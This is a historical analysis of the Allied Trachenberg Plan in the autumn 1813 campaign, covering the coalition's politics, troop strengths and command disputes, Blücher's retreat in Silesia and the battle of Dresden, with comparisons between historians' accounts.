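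The Duke of Wellington gave the best-known estimate of Napoleon's personal value. "His presence on the field made the difference of forty thousand men," he said, in the version in Napoleon Guide's *Quotes of the Duke of Wellington*. Earl Stanhope's *Notes of Conversations with the Duke of Wellington* records the remark in an entry for November 1831. In an 1836 entry, Wellington called it a loose way of talking and said that Napoleon's advantage came partly from ruling France as well as commanding its army.

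Taken literally, Wellington's remark would make an army of 120,000 under Napoleon worth 160,000 under someone else. Under the square law, that is equivalent to making each man about 1.8 times as effective. But the remark was an opinion, from a man who had fought Napoleon's marshals for years in Portugal and Spain but Napoleon himself only at Waterloo.

### What the plan depended on

The plan depended on five conditions, any of which could fail: room to retreat, timely warning, simultaneous advances, troops who could beat Napoleon's marshals, and delay that favored the Allies.

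The three armies had very different amounts of room to retreat. The Army of Silesia could give up much of the province before it reached the Oder, but in the spring campaign a few weeks of steady retreat had used up a lot of ground. The Army of Bohemia could go back over the mountains towards Prague, though a large army with guns and wagons might get stuck in the passes. The Army of the North had very little room. In August it fought at Großbeeren, which Leggiere puts only twelve miles from the gates of Berlin.

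Petre argues that Berlin had no strategic value, since the government had left and the stores and treasury were empty. But he thinks its capture would have greatly affected German morale, and that French occupation of the surrounding province would have crippled Prussian recruiting. Even a militarily sound retreat could therefore lose the Prussians much of what they were fighting for.

All three armies had to know where Napoleon was. The one in front of him needed to know he was coming before he could pin it down, and the other two needed to know that he had gone. A commander who mistook Napoleon for one of his marshals might lose his army, while the opposite mistake would make him retreat from a battle he could have won.

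The Allies had plenty of light cavalry, which intercepted large numbers of French letters, while Napoleon had trouble getting information because most Germans were hostile to him. But he could still surprise the Allies. On 24 August he planned to line the Elbe with 30,000 cavalry and light artillery to make them think his whole army was at Dresden while he crossed the river further upstream. The next day, when he was only a day's march from the city, Schwarzenberg apparently had no idea he was near. Petre thinks the glow of campfires to the east should have warned the Allies that night.

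If the other two armies stayed where they were, Napoleon could pursue the retreating one for as long as he liked. They had to move before he could win and return, though not necessarily on the same day. Messages between them had to go a long way round his position in Saxony, so it helped to have a standing rule that each commander could act on without waiting for orders. Kuehn compares this to instantaneous communication, which seems too generous, because a general might know what the others wanted and still not know where Napoleon was, or might prefer to let another army take the risk.

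Advancing was also dangerous, because an army that marched on Napoleon's supply lines exposed its own. On 24 August Napoleon planned to cross the Elbe at Königstein, south-east of Dresden, on the night of the 26th with about 100,000 men and come up behind the Army of Bohemia. If the Allies had instead taken the road towards Leipzig, he would have been closer to Prague than they were and could have marched there. The plan depended on Dresden holding out without him, and he gave it up when he heard how weak the city's defences were.

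The plan also assumed that the Allies could beat the marshals, which was far from certain in July. Many Allied soldiers were recent recruits, and some of the marshals were good generals. Petre thinks that, of the marshals in Germany, only Davout, Marmont and Laurent Gouvion St Cyr, who held Dresden for Napoleon, might have been able to command an army of 70,000 or 80,000. St Cyr himself wrote of an earlier stage of the campaign that nobody on either side could command more than 50,000 men.

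A marshal who defended a river would also be harder to beat than one who advanced. When Napoleon left Silesia on 23 August, he told Macdonald to push Blücher back beyond Jauer and then hold the Bober with about 100,000 men and a chain of fortified posts. If Macdonald had stayed behind the river, Blücher could have fought him only by attacking a force of roughly his own size in prepared positions, and under the rule he should probably have refused.

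Finally, retreating and waiting made sense only if the Allies were getting stronger. On the figures that Petre takes from the German historian Caemmerer, they were:

| | Allies | Napoleon |
|---|---|---|
| Field armies | 512,000 | 450,000 |
| Reserves and besieging forces | 143,000 | none |
| Fortress garrisons | 112,000 | 77,000 |
| Total | 767,000 | 527,000 |

The Allies' numerical advantage in the field was fairly small at first, though Kuehn gives a larger one, with over 570,000 men against about 410,000. Either way, most of the reinforcements still to come were Allied. The Russian general Levin August von Bennigsen was bringing another 60,000 men from Poland, and Prussia was adding recruits daily, while Napoleon had already gathered nearly all the men he could expect for the time being.

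But a long campaign could also break up the coalition. Austria had only just joined, and a bad defeat might have persuaded Emperor Francis to make peace. Retreats tired the Allied soldiers as well as the French, and Allied commanders would have found it hard to explain to their men why they kept marching away from an enemy they outnumbered.

### If Napoleon stayed put

The plan did not make clear what the allied armies should do if Napoleon waited near Dresden. They did not have to retreat, since he was not advancing on any of them, but they could not safely advance either until he had committed himself elsewhere. The first army to come close would be the easiest for him to attack. Its commander could still retreat when Napoleon turned on him, but with only a day's march between them, he might learn of the move too late.

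Napoleon meant to begin more or less this way. His plan of 12 August was to send about 120,000 men towards Berlin under his marshals and keep nearly 300,000 between Görlitz and Dresden, ready to exploit the Allies' mistakes. He wanted a great battle early in the campaign, two or three marches from his base instead of six or seven. Petre says critics agree in admiring the defensive part of the plan for its use of interior lines. If the Army of Bohemia came over the mountains towards Dresden, St Cyr would delay it, Vandamme would join him in a day and a half, and Napoleon would arrive from Görlitz in four marches with the Guard and another corps.

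The Allies could have waited too. Their numbers were growing, while Napoleon had to feed a huge army in Saxony, a region Marmont already described as exhausted. He also needed a victory to keep the German states on his side. Or the Allies could have attacked the marshals marching on Berlin and raided his supplies while the Army of Bohemia kept its distance. But keeping a large army in camp was expensive, and three monarchs with a superior force found it hard to wait. According to History of War, this gap in the plan led to the Army of Bohemia's August offensive, because Napoleon's brief pause encouraged the Allied leaders to risk a general advance, which gave him the battle he wanted at Dresden.

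## Keeping several governments and three armies to one plan

A commander who retreated from Napoleon had to trust the other two commanders to attack. When the Allies settled the plan in July, they had little reason to. Austria, which was to supply more than half of the largest army, was still neutral. The last time Austrians and Russians had fought Napoleon together, at Austerlitz, Austria had made peace within a month.

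### Austria's hidden army

After 1809, the Austrian treasury could not have paid for a much larger army even if Napoleon had not limited it to 150,000 men. Messman (2020), in *The Austrian Army in the War of the Sixth Coalition*, puts the army's budget at over 250 million florins in 1809 and 47 million in 1811, though he notes that falling prices made the cut less severe.

On Radetzky's advice, the army sent most of its privates home so that it could keep its officers and sergeants and stay within the limit. In regiments from outside Hungary, a company that had 180 men in 1809 now kept 60 under arms, and the rest stayed on the regiment's list. Under Radetzky's scheme, the men sent home had to report any change of address or occupation and could not emigrate. Surplus officers went on half pay, ready for recall. After the reduction, 259,000 men were still on the rolls.

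Men who were liable for conscription but whom the army had no room for joined reserve battalions. They drilled for four weeks in the first year and three weeks in each later year, and otherwise lived as civilians. With these reserves, a regiment of about 720 men could grow to several thousand without needing many new officers.

Napoleon noticed at least part of this. In 1812 he required Austria to send a corps to Russia, and this corps did not count towards the limit. He told Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, that five or six regiments would have been enough, but the Austrians had built the corps from the cadres of twenty (a cadre is the core of officers and trained men around which a unit can be filled up). Metternich replied that the Austrian army was mostly cadres by then. This was true, but using twenty regiments also let Austria bring battalions from all of them up to strength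 with Napoleon's permission.

By the end of 1812 Austria had about 200,000 men. On 9 May 1813, a week after Lützen, Radetzky wanted at least 120,000 on the Bohemian border but could find only 87,000, of whom perhaps 77,000 would be available to fight. He warned that the preparations could not stay hidden for long, and at one point suggested calling up the Landwehr under cover of a large training exercise. Metternich and Schwarzenberg at first refused to mobilise fully, because equipment was short and they still thought a diplomatic settlement was possible. The government called up the reservists on 22 June and more than 50,000 Landwehr at the beginning of July.

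### Metternich and the armistice

Metternich spent the armistice offering to mediate. Under a treaty signed with Russia and Prussia at Reichenbach on 27 June, Austria was to put a set of terms to Napoleon and go to war if he refused them. *Complexity in Coalition Operations* (Turner, 2003) dates this treaty to 14 June, but that was the day Britain signed its own treaty with Prussia there.

The day before, Metternich had met Napoleon in Dresden. Austria's demands included giving up the Duchy of Warsaw, his Polish satellite, and returning the Illyrian provinces on the Adriatic. Napoleon rejected them but agreed to a peace congress in Prague and a longer armistice. Metternich had asked Schwarzenberg whether an extension would help Austria more than France, and how long it should be. Schwarzenberg answered that twenty days would let him mobilise tens of thousands more men. The two sides moved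 the end of the armistice from 20 July to 10 August, with six more days before fighting could resume. By Messman's account, about 60,000 Austrians moved from half-ready units into mobile ones around the end of that period.

Historians disagree about whether Metternich wanted the Prague congress to succeed. Turner thinks Metternich knew his proposals would fail and was buying time. Messman also doubts that the talks were serious, but says Metternich wanted Napoleon to stay on the French throne because he kept order in France and a strong France would balance Russia. Napoleon did little to test Metternich's intentions. His envoy, Caulaincourt, did not arrive until 28 July, with less than two weeks left. Metternich may not have had to decide between peace and war until then. If Napoleon accepted, Austria would regain lost territory without fighting, and if he refused, Austria would have a larger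 army.

Austria declared war on 12 August. It had 298,000 men in fully mobilised units that month, including 127,000 in the Army of Bohemia, 39,000 on the Danube and 37,000 for a campaign in Italy. Metternich told Schwarzenberg that a power with 300,000 men in the field came first and the others were auxiliaries. That figure was about right for Austria as a whole, but fewer than half of those men were in the main theatre, where Messman thinks the Russians eventually contributed more. Austria's influence probably owed as much to timing as to numbers, since Russia and Prussia had just lost two battles without Austrian help.

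### Treaties and money

When Russia and Prussia became allies in February, each promised not to make a separate peace. In mid-June Britain signed treaties with both at Reichenbach that extended the promise to all three. Britain agreed to pay Prussia about £667,000 for 1813 in return for an army of 80,000 men, and Russia about £1.33 million for 150,000. Sweden already had a treaty from March, under which it would receive £1 million and send 30,000 men to Germany. Britain also agreed to support Bernadotte's claim to Norway, which then belonged to the Danish crown. He therefore had a war aim that had little to do with Germany, and good reason to keep his Swedish troops intact to pursue it.

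A promise not to make a separate peace was hard to enforce. Prussia's treaty with Russia in November 1805 had lasted only until Napoleon won at Austerlitz. Britain had somewhat more leverage through its subsidies, which it paid in instalments and could stop. According to Kuehn, Britain sent two senior envoys to the Continent to make sure the Allies used its money and supplies well.

British ships also carried weapons and clothing to the Baltic ports. Kuehn writes that these shipments clothed, fed and armed almost the whole Prussian army. This seems too strong, at least for August. Sked quotes an Austrian historian who described most of the Prussian Landwehr at the start of the campaign as barefoot and in linen suits, with some men carrying only pikes. The historian had no wish to flatter the Prussians, but his description fits Gneisenau's worries about weapons during the armistice. The Army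 of Bohemia had no coast nearby and was harder to supply by sea, and its Austrian soldiers had shortages too. In mid-July an Austrian staff officer noted that uniforms were reaching the Landwehr slowly.

Austria went to war without a formal alliance with Russia or Prussia. Turner thinks this was because Metternich still wanted to be able to mediate and did not want to cut Austria off from France entirely. At Teplitz, on 9 September, Austria, Russia and Prussia each promised to keep at least 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace. Britain and Austria signed a treaty there on 3 October, which included a subsidy of £1 million.

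The Army of Bohemia lost the battle of Dresden two weeks before the September treaties, so Austria had not yet signed the pledge meant to keep it in the coalition when it had most reason to leave. Allied victories elsewhere in the same week as Dresden probably did more to keep Austria in the coalition than any written agreement.

### Who served in which army

All three armies were multinational:

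| Army | Commander | Strength in August | Troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohemia | Schwarzenberg, an Austrian | About 230,000 | 127,000 Austrians; about 100,000 Russians and Prussians |
| Silesia | Blücher, a Prussian | About 105,000 | 66,490 Russians; 38,484 Prussians |
| North | Bernadotte, for Sweden | About 110,000 | More than half Prussian; about a quarter Russian and a fifth Swedish |

The totals for the Armies of Bohemia and of the North come from Turner, who gives the Army of Silesia only 95,000 men. The breakdown of Blücher's army comes from Friederich, as cited by Sked, who uses it to show that nearly two-thirds of the army was Russian, though German historians treated it as Prussia's own.

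Mixing troops from different countries in each army made it difficult for a government to leave the war. If Frederick William had made peace, he would have had to withdraw his troops from three armies, two of them under foreign command. Alexander would have had the same trouble. The mixing also prevented Napoleon from knocking a country out of the war by destroying one army, as he had done to Prussia in 1806. If he had destroyed the Army of Silesia, Prussia would have lost some 38,000 men but still had most of its soldiers in the field.

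But the arrangement bound Austria and Sweden less than the others. Nearly all the Austrians in Germany were in the Army of Bohemia or on the Danube, and all of Bernadotte's Swedes were in his own army, so either government could have called its men home with a single order. Austria would have had to deal with about 100,000 Russians and Prussians on its territory, which was some deterrent, but its departure would still have done the most damage.

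It is also unclear how far the Allies mixed the armies for this reason. Under the Protocol, Russians and Prussians went to Bohemia for the military purpose of making the central army strong enough. Russians and Prussians had fought together since the spring, and leaving some of them together in Silesia was easiest. The political benefit was real, and the monarchs may well have seen it, but they could have chosen the same arrangement without considering it.

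Sked writes that Blücher's corps commanders all hated one another. When the Russians first told Blücher about Radetzky's plan, he refused even to consider retreating.

### How many men each side had

Before the fighting resumed, Radetzky thought that the Allies would be outnumbered. In his draft of 7 July he gave them 405,000 men to Napoleon's 450,000. Later historians have nearly all given the Allies the advantage, but they disagree about its size:

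| Estimate | Allies | Napoleon | Allies per French soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radetzky, July 1813 | 405,000 | 450,000 | 0.90 |
| Caemmerer, used by Petre | 512,000 | 450,000 | 1.14 |
| Turner | 570,000 | 442,000 | 1.29 |
| Sked | 570,000 | 410,000 | 1.39 |

Another count, 530,500 against 421,961, gives a ratio of 1.26. Such exact figures are misleading, because the armies did not know how many men they had. Friederich often found regiments and battalions missing from the corps he described. Karl von Müffling, Blücher's quartermaster-general, told Radetzky that the Russians exaggerated their strength and that only their commander and his chief of staff knew the real numbers. George Cathcart, the British officer who printed the Protocol, claimed that Austria never put more than 50,000 men in the field. His claim is hard to believe, and Sked considers him violently anti-Austrian, but it shows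 how much even well-placed observers disagreed.

The differences matter for judging the plan. Under Lanchester's square law, a ratio of 1.14 would make the Allies about 30 percent stronger than an equally skilled enemy, and a ratio of 1.39 over 90 percent stronger. If the lower ratio is correct, Radetzky was right to wear Napoleon down before fighting him. If the higher one is correct, the Prussians who wanted an early decisive battle have a better case, although the Allies would still have had to get their three armies to it at the same time. Radetzky had to plan with the numbers he had in July, and he had good reason to be cautious based on them.

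### Schwarzenberg's command

Alexander wanted to be commander-in-chief. Sir Robert Wilson, a British general with the Allied armies, wrote in August that he had never seen a man more anxious to get the post. The Tsar also proposed Archduke Charles, who had beaten Napoleon at Aspern. Metternich insisted on Schwarzenberg and got him. After Leipzig, Alexander tried again. He admitted that he did not understand the job well enough but said that a council would direct him. Metternich told him that Austria would never consent and that a council on a battlefield could bring only misfortune.

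The Allies had already seen what happened when Tsar Alexander interfered. In the spring their commander was the Russian general Peter Wittgenstein. He had no authority over two of the Russian corps, and Alexander sometimes sent them orders without telling him. Before Lützen, Alexander changed where the army was to assemble. At Bautzen, Wittgenstein correctly guessed that the main attack would come from the north, but Alexander expected it in the south and moved troops there. Wittgenstein resigned soon afterwards.

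Schwarzenberg had more authority than Wittgenstein, though less than his title suggested. He was supposed to direct the strategy of all three armies, but Blücher and Bernadotte were too far away for him to control, and even within the Army of Bohemia he had trouble controlling the Russians and Prussians. Alexander, Frederick William and Emperor Francis travelled with his headquarters, each with his own military advisers. They were absolute monarchs, so Schwarzenberg could not simply give orders to their generals.

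Schwarzenberg's worst problem was Barclay. He complained to Francis that Barclay had no sense of obedience and was extremely jealous. He also complained that Wittgenstein and the Prussian general Friedrich von Kleist, who each led a corps, received his orders late or in contradictory versions. He said he could not take responsibility for the results, and he almost resigned. In a September letter, he described the people around him as "weaklings, fools of all kinds, eccentric project-makers, intriguers, blockheads, gossips, fault-finders".

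Schwarzenberg had to call councils of war to settle strategy. Sked reports that there were 17 and that Schwarzenberg got his way in nine. After the others he had to win back his authority with Metternich's help. The councils cannot all have been equally important, but a commander-in-chief who lost nearly half of them did not command in the ordinary sense. Alexander also kept the final say over his own troops. At Leipzig he told Schwarzenberg to do as he liked with the Austrians, but decided himself where the Russian reserves would go.

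Turner compares Schwarzenberg to Dwight Eisenhower, who led the Western Allies in Europe in the Second World War. He argues that Schwarzenberg achieved unity of effort through patience and tact, though he never achieved unity of command. Sked gives him similar credit. Schwarzenberg put up with a great deal, and it is hard to think of another general whom all three monarchs would have tolerated.

The plan made Schwarzenberg's job as commander-in-chief easier. Each army had a standing rule for what to do when Napoleon approached, so the Allies did not need a council of war to decide whether Blücher should retreat. The three monarchs were all at Schwarzenberg's headquarters, so their quarrels mostly affected his army. The quarrels did most harm at Dresden, where the Allies were still arguing about whether to call off an attack when it began. Blücher and Bernadotte had disobedient subordinates,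 but neither had a monarch at his headquarters supervising him.

### Messages and liaison officers

News travelled no faster than a horse. In April, by Turner's dates, Wittgenstein learned of his appointment as commander-in-chief two days after it was made, although he was with the army he was to command. In July, the allies took about a week to exchange plans between Trachenberg, the Austrian headquarters and Reichenbach, but that was during the armistice, when couriers had no French patrols to avoid.

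Once the fighting resumed, couriers from Teplitz to Bernadotte near Berlin had to detour round Saxony, a ride of roughly 500 km. At an estimated 100 km a day, with fresh horses along the way, a message would have taken five days and the reply another five, though a fast rider could do better. Napoleon needed about the same ten days, in the earlier example, to march from Dresden to Silesia and back. Blücher was closer, perhaps two or three days from Schwarzenberg by courier.

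So the Allied commanders could pass on news, but they could not consult one another about a move that Napoleon was already making. Kuehn argues that the speed of communication matters less than whether subordinates understand what their commander wants, and he sees well-trained staffs as the best substitute for a telegraph. Napoleon sent some of his long-distance messages by optical telegraph, which used signal arms on towers, but the towers could not move with an army.

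Officers attached to another army's headquarters filled some of the gaps. The Austrian staff officer Latour, for example, took Radetzky's plan to Reichenbach with instructions to go through certain points with Alexander in detail, which a written order could not do. Such officers could explain why their own commander wanted something, report what their hosts were actually doing and press them to do more. British commissioners with the main armies reported to London, and the Allied generals had reason to be polite to them because Britain was subsidising their armies.

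Liaison officers were not always reliable. Lord Cathcart, George Cathcart's father, was the British representative with the Russians. Charles Stewart, his colleague with the Prussians, complained that Cathcart was becoming more Russian than English. An officer who lived with an army for months could easily adopt its grievances, and his reports then made mistrust worse.

### The coalition of 1799

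Fourteen years earlier, Austria, Russia and Britain had fought France in the Second Coalition, and for several months they did very well. While Napoleon was in Egypt, the Russian general Alexander Suvorov led a combined Austrian and Russian army that drove the French out of most of northern Italy by August 1799.

The Austrians then wanted to act as they pleased in Italy, so Suvorov was to take his Russians over the Alps to Switzerland and join Alexander Korsakov's Russian army near Zürich. Archduke Charles, whose Austrians had been holding the French there, marched away to the Rhine before Suvorov arrived, leaving Korsakov with about 30,000 Russians and a smaller Austrian force nearby. On 25 and 26 September the French general André Masséna routed Korsakov. Suvorov came over the St Gotthard pass too late to help and had to escape through the mountains. Tsar Paul, furious with the Austrians,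 recalled his armies, and Austria fought on without Russia until Napoleon and his generals beat it the following year.

The bookseller Blackwell's, summarising a study by Kuehn on its website, says the coalition of 1799 failed because it lacked a common goal, whereas the Allies of 1813 shared the goal of liberating Germany. This is partly true, since Austria in 1799 was more interested in keeping Italy than in helping the Russians. But the governments of 1813 also disagreed about a great deal. Alexander wanted to overthrow Napoleon, Metternich did not, and Frederick William saw no reason to march on Paris. They agreed on what to do over the next few months, which was enough for the autumn campaign.

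The military arrangements also differed from those of 1799. Charles had no standing rule then for what to do if Masséna attacked Korsakov, and when the attack came he was too far away to help. The Trachenberg Plan included a rule for an attack on one of the allied armies. Mixing troops from different countries did not guarantee cooperation, since Suvorov's army had also been mixed. The trouble in 1799 began when the governments separated their troops to pursue different aims.

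Success had also made the earlier allies careless. Turner observes that coalitions tend to divide as the danger recedes and unite when it returns. By August 1799 the French had lost most of Italy, and the Austrian government was free to think about what it would keep. In August 1813, by contrast, Napoleon had won the last two major battles and was at Dresden, with over 400,000 men under his command in Germany.

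## Refusing battle in practice, from Silesia to Dresden

Napoleon marched against two of the three Allied armies in the second half of August. Blücher retreated from him in Silesia on 21 August, as the plan required. Five days later the Army of Bohemia fought him at Dresden and lost.

### Blücher's objection and his advance

On 11 August, before leaving for Bohemia, Barclay met Blücher at Reichenbach to go over Blücher's orders. In the translation Kuehn prints, Blücher was to avoid a major battle, but to close with the French at once if they turned on the Army of Bohemia. Petre thinks Blücher needed such definite instructions because he was the one Allied commander who did not fear Napoleon and might have thrown his army at him.

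Blücher objected to the restriction. He wanted to be free to attack whenever Napoleon was absent, even if the French had not moved first, and Barclay agreed. But Barclay did not tell Count Langeron, one of Blücher's Russian corps commanders, so Langeron began the campaign thinking the more cautious orders still applied.

Blücher crossed the armistice line on 14 August, three days before the fighting was due to resume, according to History of War's *Combat of the Bobr or Lowenberg, 21 August 1813*. The French fell back to the Bober. On the way, Ney's troops ended up among Blücher's columns, and Blücher saw a chance to cut them off, but Langeron refused to cooperate and Ney got away. Kuehn treats this as the first of several acts of disobedience, which is a little harsh because Langeron was following the only version of the orders he had seen. By the evening of 20 August, the Army of Silesia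 stood on the east bank of the Bober, opposite Löwenberg.

### Napoleon in Silesia

Napoleon had left Dresden on 15 August without knowing where the main Allied army was. The next day a spy told him that most of the Russians in Silesia had gone to Bohemia, and he concluded that Blücher had at most 50,000 men, about half the real number. On 19 August he went a short way into Bohemia, as far as Gabel, and found that the Austrians were marching west with a large Russian force behind them. He expected news of his visit to bring both forces back, and he calculated that 65,000 men in the mountain passes could hold them while he destroyed Blücher.

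Napoleon attacked on the 21st. The French took Löwenberg easily, repaired the damaged bridge and advanced on the heights across the river, where they found Blücher already retreating. In the earlier example, the Army of Silesia began its retreat two days before Napoleon could reach it. This time Blücher waited much longer to retreat, and his advance guards stayed behind to slow the French.

By midday on the 22nd Blücher's army was drawn up for battle between Adelsdorf and Pilgramsdorf, in a position he had prepared along the Deichsel stream. The French attacked Langeron on the left, who immediately fell back well past the prepared position. This exposed the rest of the army, so Blücher withdrew all of it behind the Katzbach.

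Napoleon did not know about the Trachenberg Plan. On 22 August he wrote to Hugues-Bernard Maret, his foreign minister, that the Allies had expected him to retreat across the Elbe and were frightened when they saw his columns coming. He was right that their generals wanted to avoid a serious battle, but he wrongly attributed this to a lack of confidence.

That evening, at Löwenberg, Napoleon received a letter from St Cyr. St Cyr wrote that the main Allied army was behind the mountains on the Dresden side of the Elbe, and that he did not believe Napoleon's visit to Gabel would draw it away. Napoleon left the next day with the Guard, Marmont's corps and much of the cavalry. He had driven Blücher back about 30 km without bringing him to battle.

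Macdonald's troops attacked again at Goldberg on the 23rd, and Blücher withdrew to Jauer. History of War's *Combat of Goldberg, 23 August 1813* calls the attack a minor success. At Jauer he noticed that the French were pressing him less hard and guessed that Napoleon had gone. On the 24th he ordered a reconnaissance along the whole front. Two days later he was advancing again when he met Macdonald on the Katzbach and beat him.

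### The cost of retreating

Kuehn puts the Army of Silesia's losses from 21 to 23 August at almost 5,000 men, with French losses about the same. Blücher's losses were less than 5 percent of his army. But this figure leaves out much of the damage, because marching forward for a week, back for three days and then forward again wears out men who never meet the enemy.

The Landwehr suffered most. Sked describes its men as overwhelmingly peasants, along with day labourers and minor civil servants. They had been soldiers for a few months at most, and many in Blücher's army were Silesians retreating through their own province. Large numbers deserted. General Hans David von Yorck, who commanded the Prussian corps, complained to the king that the marching back and forth was ruining his troops.

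Yorck's Landwehr spent the night after the Katzbach in soaked linen trousers, most of them without shoes. The next morning, one battalion had 202 men fit for duty out of the 510 who had gone into action, and another had 271 out of 577. The losses include battle casualties, so the retreat was only partly to blame. But Petre mentions a third battalion that lost only 93 men after taking cloaks and shoes from the French dead. This suggests that cold and exhaustion did more harm than enemy fire, and that a properly clothed militia could have withstood the marching much better.

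Blücher's army could probably not have kept retreating for long. It had to retreat for only a few days before Napoleon left, and the victory on the Katzbach followed almost at once. If the retreat had lasted another week, Blücher might have lost much of his Landwehr without a battle.

### The road to Dresden

While Napoleon was in Silesia, the Army of Bohemia crossed the mountains into Saxony. The plan called for this, but the Allies struggled to agree on where to go. According to Kuehn, Schwarzenberg and Radetzky did not want a general offensive, and a council of war overruled them. Schwarzenberg then proposed to march on Leipzig and arranged his supplies accordingly. Alexander, on Moreau's advice, wanted to stay closer to Blücher and chose Dresden. Metternich told Schwarzenberg that good relations with the Allies were worth almost any sacrifice, and Schwarzenberg gave way. The army then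 had to change direction in the mountains, in wet weather and with its supplies in the wrong place. Its leading troops were tired and hungry when they reached Dresden on 25 August.

St Cyr had about 20,000 men to hold the city. The fortifications on the south side, where the Allies were, consisted of unfinished earthworks, barricades in the suburbs and a partly demolished city wall. Alexander wanted to attack at once. The accounts disagree about who supported him. Petre says Moreau was in favour and Schwarzenberg insisted on waiting for more of the Austrians. Kuehn says Schwarzenberg and Jomini were in favour and Moreau and Toll were against. The Allies put the attack off until the next day. Late that evening Wittgenstein rode over to Barclay and asked permission to storm the city in the dark, but Barclay refused because his orders ruled out an attack that day.

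The plan fully allowed an attack on the 25th, because St Cyr was alone and much weaker than the Allies. Petre thinks the Allies could well have taken the part of Dresden south of the Elbe that day. By the time they made their main attack, Napoleon had arrived, and the plan required them to withdraw.

### Why the attack went ahead

Schwarzenberg's orders for the 26th sent more than 100,000 men forward in five columns. They were to make limited attacks in the morning and a general assault at four in the afternoon. He had provided no scaling ladders for the old wall or bundles of brushwood to fill the ditches. Petre finds it almost impossible to tell whether he intended to storm the city or only to probe its defences.

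Napoleon rode into Dresden between nine and ten in the morning. At about eleven, Alexander and Frederick William were on the heights south of the city and could see French troops streaming along the road across the Elbe. Jomini said that they could no longer hope to take Dresden and should retreat to Dippoldiswalde, a town on the way back to the mountains. Alexander agreed, but Frederick William did not. After hours of discussion, they decided to cancel the four o'clock attack.

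Then three guns fired the signal for the assault, and the columns advanced. Petre leaves open whether Schwarzenberg deliberately held back the order to cancel or someone misunderstood it.

These accounts do not record the king's reasons. He could have used the numbers to justify a battle, since by five o'clock about 150,000 Allied soldiers faced 70,000 French, and Radetzky's rules allowed one when the Allies were clearly superior. But everyone on the heights could see that more French were coming.

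Blücher could order a retreat himself, but at Dresden the monarchs had to agree first. The attack was already set for a fixed hour, so it would go ahead if they took too long to decide or if the order cancelling it did not arrive.

### How Napoleon won

The afternoon assault came close to succeeding in places. Austrian infantry took one of the earthworks after its defenders ran out of ammunition, and a few men got into the gardens behind it. But the Allies kept nearly two-thirds of their army in reserve. Napoleon stood at the end of the stone bridge and sent his troops to their places in the line as they arrived. At six he counter-attacked, and by nightfall the French had regained almost everything they had lost that day.

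Two more corps and some Guard cavalry reached Napoleon overnight, which gave him 120,000 to 125,000 men. The Allies had up to 158,000 and were expecting another 21,000 under the Austrian general Johann von Klenau early the next morning, but he did not arrive before the battle ended.

On the 27th Napoleon attacked both ends of the Allied line and left his own centre thin. He could do this because the fortifications of Dresden were behind it. Petre gives roughly these numbers:

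| Part of the battlefield, 27 August | Allies | French | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, beyond the Weisseritz | 24,000 | 35,000 | The French destroyed most of the Austrian force by 2 p.m. |
| Centre | 100,000 | 41,000 | Mostly artillery fire and small attacks |
| East, towards the Elbe | 24,000 | 50,000 | The French drove the Russians back |

The Allies had more men on the field, but on the two wings together Napoleon had 85,000 against their 48,000.

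The Allied left was in a particularly bad position. The Weisseritz, a small river, runs through a deep gorge there, and after a night of heavy rain troops could cross it only at the bridges. Austrian reserves stood watching from the other side. Marshal Joachim Murat had 12,000 French cavalry on this flank and the Austrians had fewer than 2,000, while most of the Allied cavalry was in the centre with little to do. Infantry squares could normally keep cavalry off with musket fire, but the rain had wet the priming powder and most muskets would not fire. The squares had only their bayonets, and whole Austrian regiments surrendered.

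Alexander ordered a counter-attack against the French left, which Petre considers a good plan. Barclay objected that if it failed he would never get his guns back up the muddy slope. His message arrived just as a French cannonball hit Moreau, who was riding in front of the Tsar, and took off or shattered both his legs. In the confusion nobody answered Barclay, and he did nothing. Moreau died about a week later.

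That afternoon the Allied leaders held another council. Frederick William wanted to fight again the next day. Schwarzenberg said that the army had run out of bread, shoes and ammunition. Thousands of men were barefoot because the mud had sucked off their shoes. Vandamme had also crossed the Elbe upstream with about 40,000 men and was threatening the best road back to Bohemia. Most of the council voted to retreat, and the army set off that night. Napoleon expected the battle to continue and did not order a pursuit until nine the next morning.

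Petre estimates the Allied losses at 25,000 or more. Other estimates go well above 30,000, and Kuehn gives 38,000, against about 10,000 French. Much of the uncertainty is about the number of prisoners. Petre found one French return in Paris that listed 5,616 prisoners by the evening of the 27th and another that listed 12,535 in Dresden two days later. He suspected at first that the usual figures were too high. But a third return listed 23,518 prisoners up to 8 October, and he thought most of those must have come from Dresden, since the French made few other large captures.

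### Dresden as a test of the rule

Dresden, which Kuehn calls "the exception that proved the rule", is the campaign's closest test of what happened when a single Allied army fought Napoleon. The Army of Bohemia accepted battle there and lost between two and a half and four times as many men as the French, even though it outnumbered them. Blücher, who refused battle that same week, lost about as many men as the French did.

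Dresden is a weak test, though, because a good deal went wrong that had little to do with Napoleon, and an army so badly commanded might also have lost to a marshal such as Davout. The Allies attacked a fortified city a day late and without ladders. Klenau was slow, supplies had failed, and the rain happened to favour the French, who had more cavalry where it mattered.

Other things did depend on Napoleon. A marshal would probably not have pulled the Guard and two corps out of Silesia to save Dresden, and without them St Cyr would probably have lost the city. Napoleon also saw how badly the gorge isolated the Allied left. His arrival affected morale on both sides. The Allied soldiers lost confidence, according to Petre, while an artillery battery in Dresden, ordered to stand ready, changed into parade uniform under shellfire. The battle therefore supports the rule, but it doesn't show how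 much of the danger came from Napoleon himself and how much from the fresh troops he brought.

The defeat could also have been worse. Petre thinks that Napoleon might have decided the campaign if he had kept to his plan to cross the Elbe behind the Allies. As it was, Napoleon went back to Dresden on the 28th and left the pursuit to others. Two days later, at Kulm, the Allies destroyed about half of Vandamme's corps.

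### September: marches without a battle

On 30 August, before he heard about Kulm, Napoleon wrote a long note comparing a march on Prague with a march on Berlin. He was not sure he could take Prague, and going there would put him at the far end of a line that stretched to Hamburg, unable to reach the points the Allies threatened, and "mistakes would occur". He concluded that he could not accept any plan that took him away from the centre. The Allied plan was meant to restrict him in this way. His marshals had lost at Großbeeren and on the Katzbach, so he no longer dared to go far from them.

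Napoleon preferred Berlin. Petre finds the note unlike the Napoleon of earlier years, since it is full of places and hardly mentions destroying an enemy army. Leggiere similarly criticizes the whole autumn, and thinks Napoleon should have concentrated against the main Allied army instead of repeatedly sending troops toward Berlin. If they are right, the Allies' retreats only partly explain why he did not get his decisive battle.

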